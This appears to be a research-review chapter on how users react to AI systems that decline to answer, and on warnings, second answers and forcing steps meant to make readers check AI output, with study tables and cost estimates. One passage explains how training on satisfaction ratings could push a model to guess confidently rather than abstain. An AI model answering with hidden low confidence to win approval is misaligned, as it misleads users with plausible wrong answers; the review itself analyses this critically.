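Abstention is useful only if users tolerate it, and the most direct evidence on whether they do comes from *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026, the researchers showed 599 Americans 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and physics, and paired every question with a pre-written AI reply. Some replies were correct, some were deliberately generated hallucinations, and some were refusals.

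The researchers divided people into five groups. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals each, and two groups saw four each. Within each pair, one group was told only that the AI was unable to answer. The other was also given a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. In every group, half of the answers the AI gave were right and half were wrong.

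People rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with correct answers, less with hallucinations and least with refusals. They also rated hallucinations 0.82 points lower than correct answers for accuracy. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people can prefer an answer even when they recognise it as less accurate.

That is true on average, but participants did not clearly recognise the hallucinations as false. The published averages imply accuracy ratings of about 3.9 for correct answers and 3.1 for hallucinations, and even the lower rating is just above the middle of the scale. Most people probably had a mild suspicion at most. They also had not chosen the questions, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them.

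Giving a reason helped when refusals were rare:

| Refusals out of 18 replies | Satisfaction, no reason | Satisfaction, with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The rise from 1.23 to 1.91 is clear, but the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 could be due to chance. Which reason people saw made no difference. The researchers had assigned the reasons arbitrarily, so people were happier with an explanation even though it contained nothing true about the system. This result and the false reasons in Ling's experiment suggest that a product should take its stated reason from the search itself, for example from a count of the relevant pages found, rather than ask the model to supply one.

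Two refusals lowered people's average satisfaction across all 18 replies from 3.38 to 3.21, even when the system explained them. The low ratings of the refusals account for the whole drop, so the refusals did not lower people's opinion of the other answers.

People rated the answers of a system that sometimes declined as no more accurate and no more confident than those of a system that always answered. Their ratings were right in this experiment, because the refusals had replaced correct answers and hallucinations in equal numbers, leaving the remaining answers no more reliable. Nahar and colleagues nevertheless present the result as a failure to recognise the system's caution. The result is encouraging for products that decline, because one risk of marking some answers as doubtful is that readers trust the unmarked ones too much. But the experiment measured ratings, and people may behave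 differently when they have to accept or reject an answer.

Reactions varied with people's need for cognitive closure, or dislike of uncertainty, which Nahar and colleagues measured with six statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". People with a high need for closure rated the system that never declined 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that did. They may also be among the users who most need refusals, because they were worse at telling correct answers from hallucinations. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than hallucinations, compared with a gap of 0.93 points for people with a low need for closure.

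### Other ways to decline

A bare refusal leaves the user with nothing, so designers have suggested more helpful forms. The table gives five of them.

| Form | What the user gets | When it fits | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Only the fact that the system declined | Nothing more is available | Very low satisfaction |
| Refusal with a reason | Some idea of what went wrong | The system has a true reason to give | Higher satisfaction when refusals are rare |
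| Partial answer | The supported part, with the gap pointed out | The sources cover part of the question | Proposed |
| Best pages found | Links without a summary | Pages exist but do not settle the question | Indirect |
| Question back | A request for the missing detail | Only the user has that detail | Proposed |

Tests of refusals have focused on wording. Nahar and colleagues cite Wester and colleagues, who found that brief denials frustrated users more than replies that gave more information or pointed them elsewhere, and Zheng and colleagues, whose participants preferred explained refusals to direct ones but liked full answers best. These results don't show which kind of reply leads people to the right answer. Nahar and colleagues leave partial answers, redirections and clarifying questions to future work.

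The best way to decline probably depends on why the system can't answer. If a user asks how much medicine to give a dog, the system should ask what the dog weighs, which could lead to a correct answer within seconds. A follow-up question wouldn't help if science hasn't settled the matter. If a question rests on a false premise, the system should say so, because declining without comment wouldn't correct the user's mistake.

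Of the five failure signals, a partial answer wastes the least, and Mohammadi's pilot suggests that a one-sentence instruction can get a model to point out what its source lacks. But a partial answer is also the weakest signal, because it looks like an ordinary answer and a reader in a hurry could miss the sentence about the gap.

A system that declines to answer can still show the best pages it found, which restores most of the signals of an old results page. Google already does this when it withholds an AI Overview without telling users. Adding a line such as "No summary, because these pages disagree" would warn them. Browsing data from Chapekis and colleagues suggest that people may also be more willing to open pages when there is no summary.

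A useful experiment would give people all five forms on questions the system can't answer, then record what they do next, such as searching, leaving the question open, guessing or asking another chatbot. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with an AI's advice almost never said "I don't know". If a chatbot's "I don't know" made people readier to say the same, satisfaction ratings would not show that benefit.

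### The pressure to answer

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of single replies, and Nahar and colleagues warn that such ratings could teach a model to guess. In their study, people rated their satisfaction with a hallucination at roughly 3.0 and with the best kind of refusal at 1.91. A model trained only on these ratings would do better by guessing even if its guess were certain to be wrong, so its confidence threshold for answering, as Kalai and colleagues use the term, would be zero.

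The pressure to avoid refusals may be weaker once the product is finished. After all 18 replies, people rated the AI system on 13 items, including how trustworthy and useful it was and whether they intended to use it again. The five groups' ratings did not differ measurably. A company that judged its product by overall opinion might therefore see no harm from occasional refusals. But the session lasted only about 17 minutes, and people could not switch to a competitor that would answer the questions the system declined.

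The scores from October 2026 also suggest that companies have some choice in how often their models decline to answer. Google's model declines over a third of the questions and leads the ranking, while Anthropic's declines far fewer and is close behind. A public ranking that subtracts wrong answers gives developers a reason to let their models decline, which tests of accuracy alone never did, although companies can still advertise whichever number suits them.

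A company also has less reason than its users to prefer a refusal to a wrong answer. A refusal annoys the user at once, but a wrong answer harms the company only if someone notices. Suppose a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, so the system should answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. If users notice only 40% of the errors, and the company counts only those, the average harm it counts per wrong answer drops to 1.2 times the benefit of a right one, and the threshold drops to about 55%. The system would then give answers that are between 55% and 75% likely to be right, and users would be better off without them.

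## Warnings, second answers and steps that make readers check

When a system does answer, the simplest way to make readers careful is a standing notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". Two other designs are more demanding. One shows several answers to the same question, and the other makes readers do something before they can accept an answer.

### A notice that never changes

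A warning that is the same on every answer can help users find errors only if it makes them read more carefully or look something up.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) found that a warning somewhat improved people's detection of errors. They showed 419 people in the United States 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were right, six contained a small invention and six a glaring one. For example, "white" in one right answer became a "pale violet hue" in the version with a small error and "a brilliant shade of neon green" in the version with a glaring one. Half the participants saw a general notice with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Everyone rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 for a wrong answer counted as detecting the error.

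| Answer | Rating, no notice | Rating, notice | Detected, no notice | Detected, notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Small error | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Glaring error | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48.4% | 57.4% |

The notice lowered the ratings of wrong answers but not of right ones, so it seems to have helped people detect errors rather than made them doubt every answer. But people who saw it still missed more than two-thirds of the small errors, and they liked and shared wrong answers as often as people who didn't see it. The conditions also favoured the notice, because it appeared with each answer, participants were asked to judge accuracy, and readers could have suspected some of the errors without looking anything up.

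Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three cases, each of which fitted two diagnoses, and then read a reply, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the one they had not chosen. They changed 15.3% of their diagnoses without the warning and 15.9% with it. Because both diagnoses fitted every case, the trial measured whether students accepted the advice, not whether they could detect errors. The students rarely took the advice even without the warning, so there was little room for the warning to reduce acceptance. The margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a change.

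A third experiment, reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), had mixed results. It gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose beans or sweets they had to count. People answered first, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might lack information about their situation. On the logic questions, where half the advice was wrong, the reminder led people to follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often. On the jars, it made people move less towards the advice but did not improve the balance between following right and wrong advice. Final accuracy did not differ measurably on either task, and the gain on the logic questions may not carry over to others because the experiment used only two.

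In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed these and similar experiments on reliance. They concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the designs they examined.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly people stop noticing such a warning. The experiments by Nahar and colleagues in 2024 and by Bo and colleagues were short, with median completion times of about 16 minutes and under 10 minutes. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect over time, and suggest varying where it appears or showing it only where errors are common. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that the major chatbots all carry such warnings already, and people still accept wrong answers. Students in the simulated chemical plant soon ignored most alarms when only one in ten was true. If a system is wrong 10%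 of the time, a warning on every answer is also warranted only one time in ten.

### Naming the weak spots

A more specific warning describes where a system tends to fail. A car-shopping assistant, for example, might warn that it often mixes up the cargo space figures for seats up and seats down. Blanchard and colleagues cite Cabrera and colleagues (2023), who gave people descriptions of an AI's typical failures in three kinds of task. People then found more of the AI's errors and relied on it more appropriately. Spearing and colleagues (2025) instead tried to discredit AI as a source in general. Their message lowered people's trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of the specific false statements they then read.

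The difference makes sense if doubting, checking and rejecting are separate steps, as the review argues. A general warning may make readers doubt an answer, but someone who doubts every sentence equally has no reason to check one before another. The evidence for specific warnings is thin, though, and they are more work for the company, which has to find out what its system gets wrong, for instance with seeded errors, and rewrite the warning when a new model makes different mistakes.

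### Several answers to one question

A page of search results could show that sources disagreed. Designers can make some disagreement visible again by running the same model twice or asking a second model.

*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) asked 252 people a single question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? They answered, read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant, and then answered again. They could not search for the answer. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany. The table covers people whose first answer differed from the one in all or most of their passages.

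| What they read | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two or three that agreed | 25 of 26 | 15 of 16 |
| Three, with one dissenting | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

A dissenting passage cut how often people switched answers by about 25 percentage points, from 96% to 71% when the majority was right and from 94% to 69% when it was wrong. Discrimination (d′) was close to zero in both cases. Disagreement made people more likely to stick with what they already thought, which helped those who had been right and hurt those who had been wrong. The groups are small, but there is no sign that people worked out which passage to believe. Some just counted how many passages gave each answer, including one participant who felt confident because Germany "came out twice".

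When two passages conflict, neither answer has a majority, so Lee and colleagues looked at scores on three questions about the content, including which country was right. Scores were slightly higher when the two passages disagreed, but only after the researchers adjusted for how many passages were correct and which came first. There was no such gain with three passages, perhaps because people skimmed them. People also did worse on the main question when a wrong passage came first.

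The researchers recommend showing two answers when a model is less than about 90% accurate and one when it is more accurate. Their simulation doesn't support that cutoff, because the benefit of a second passage grew as accuracy rose. Newer evidence is only a little more encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found that seeing a model's two best candidate answers helped people mainly on questions the model had got right.

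### When the answers share a mistake

Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and give the same wrong answer to 50. They disagree on 100 questions, and each model is right on half of those. They agree on the other 900, including the 50 shared errors. An answer they agree on therefore has about a 5.6% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for an answer from one model, so agreement is useful but far from proof. A reader who checks only the disagreements will accept all 50 shared errors and trust them more than if only one model had answered.

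Of the 16 people in the Nobel experiment who first answered correctly and then read two or three wrong passages that all agreed, 15 abandoned their answer.

Running one model twice is the weakest version of this design, because some errors recur in every reply. Tan and colleagues found that different models share fewer of the mistakes they learned in training. But different models can still pick up the same mistake from the same web page. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had three copies of the model GLM-4.7-Flash debate ethics questions until they reached a consensus. On 114 questions, they were right 88% of the time when none had false information. Accuracy fell to 72% when one copy received a false fact and to 55% when all three did.

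The middle figure matters most for a designer. Two copies had no false information, yet the group still did much worse, and a reader who saw only the agreed answer would not have known that the copies had started from different facts. If a product consults several models, it should show the answer each one gave before they influenced one another, along with the sources each one used. Leaving readers to find a second opinion may not help much. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people did no better on the questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual.

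### Making readers think first

Hospitals and airlines use checklists and enforced pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested them on people using AI advice, in an experiment with 199 participants before chatbots were common.

Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The three forcing designs did not differ measurably, so the table combines them. It shows how well people picked the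 ingredient, and the third row is calculated from the others.

| Measure | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the advice was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps made people better at telling good advice from bad (d′ rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5) but also more reluctant to follow either (acceptance bias, c, fell from about 0.5 to 0.2). The gain on wrong advice and the apparent loss on right advice nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Even with a forcing step, people did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI to mislead them.

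People in this experiment found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but the drops in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. These ratings support a weaker claim than the one researchers often cite the experiment for, that people dislike the designs that help them most. However, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. On the whole task, including the choice of replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved measurably when the advice was wrong.

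### Forcing steps with language models

The most promising test with generated answers made some people search. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave each of 560 people nine questions with generated answers. Three answers were correct, three had small errors and three had glaring errors. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results before rating each answer.

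Both groups with search results rated wrong answers as less accurate than the group without them did. Only the people who ran their own search also rated right answers as more accurate, and they were the most confident in their judgements. Designers want this result because it improves judgement of both kinds of answer. But both groups with search results rated the model lower on qualities such as competence and helpfulness, and on whether they would use it again. Those lower ratings may be partly deserved, because two-thirds of the model's answers were wrong.

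The experiment shows what happens when everyone checks answers to general questions, but not whether people would tolerate a compulsory search every time they looked something up. Few companies would risk requiring one in their products.

Bo and colleagues tried a gentler step, in which the advice gave the reasoning for an answer but not the answer itself. Readers had to work out which option the reasoning supported or, in the jar task, do the last step of the calculation. They followed wrong advice less often on both tasks, but they took significantly longer. In the jar task, they also ignored more good advice when any move towards the advice counted as following it. As with the reminder, their final answers were not measurably more accurate.

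Forcing steps have failed in other tests. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites one with 373 people in which three such steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They did least for people who dislike effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research on steps meant to counter hallucinations, such as reading the source first or forming one's own answer, as evidence that forcing can even worsen automation bias. One possible reason is that completing the steps makes people feel they have already checked. A reader at home could also switch to another browser tab during a 30-second wait.

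### When the extra minutes pay

Suppose a product adds the 30-second wait to 1,000 answers, and people then accept 48% of the wrong ones instead of 64%. Users wait 500 minutes in total. If 250 answers are wrong, as in the meal experiment, the wait prevents 40 errors, or one for every 12.5 minutes of waiting. The table shows the same calculation for lower error rates. The last two columns show the results when only answers flagged by a detector have the wait, assuming as before that it flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones.

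| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Errors avoided, wait on all | Minutes per error avoided | Errors avoided, wait on flagged | Minutes per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 40 | 12.5 | 28 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 16 | 31 | 11 | 7 |
| 50 | 8 | 63 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 313 | 1.1 | 47 |

The wait saves time only if accepting a wrong answer would waste more minutes than it takes to prevent that. With 100 wrong answers and 10 minutes lost on each one that people accept, a wait on every answer loses time overall, while a wait on only the flagged answers saves some. If an error wastes only 3 minutes, neither wait saves time. Preventing a wrong drug dose could justify even the 313 minutes in the bottom row, though a pharmacist's check might be a better use of the time.

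These figures are probably optimistic, because they assume that the wait works as well when errors are rare and people have already seen it a hundred times. They also leave out the right answers that people reject. In the meal experiment, the forcing steps seem to have increased rejections of right answers by about five percentage points, although that estimate comes from rounded averages and could be due to chance. At that rate, adding a wait to 900 right answers would lead to 45 more rejections. If readers spend a minute checking each of these and then accept it, the time spent per error avoided rises only from 31 minutes to 34. If they have no way to check and choose something else, as in the experiment, the wait prevents 19 errors but causes 45 new ones. A forcing step on a mostly reliable system can therefore do more harm than good unless the evidence is right there for readers to check.
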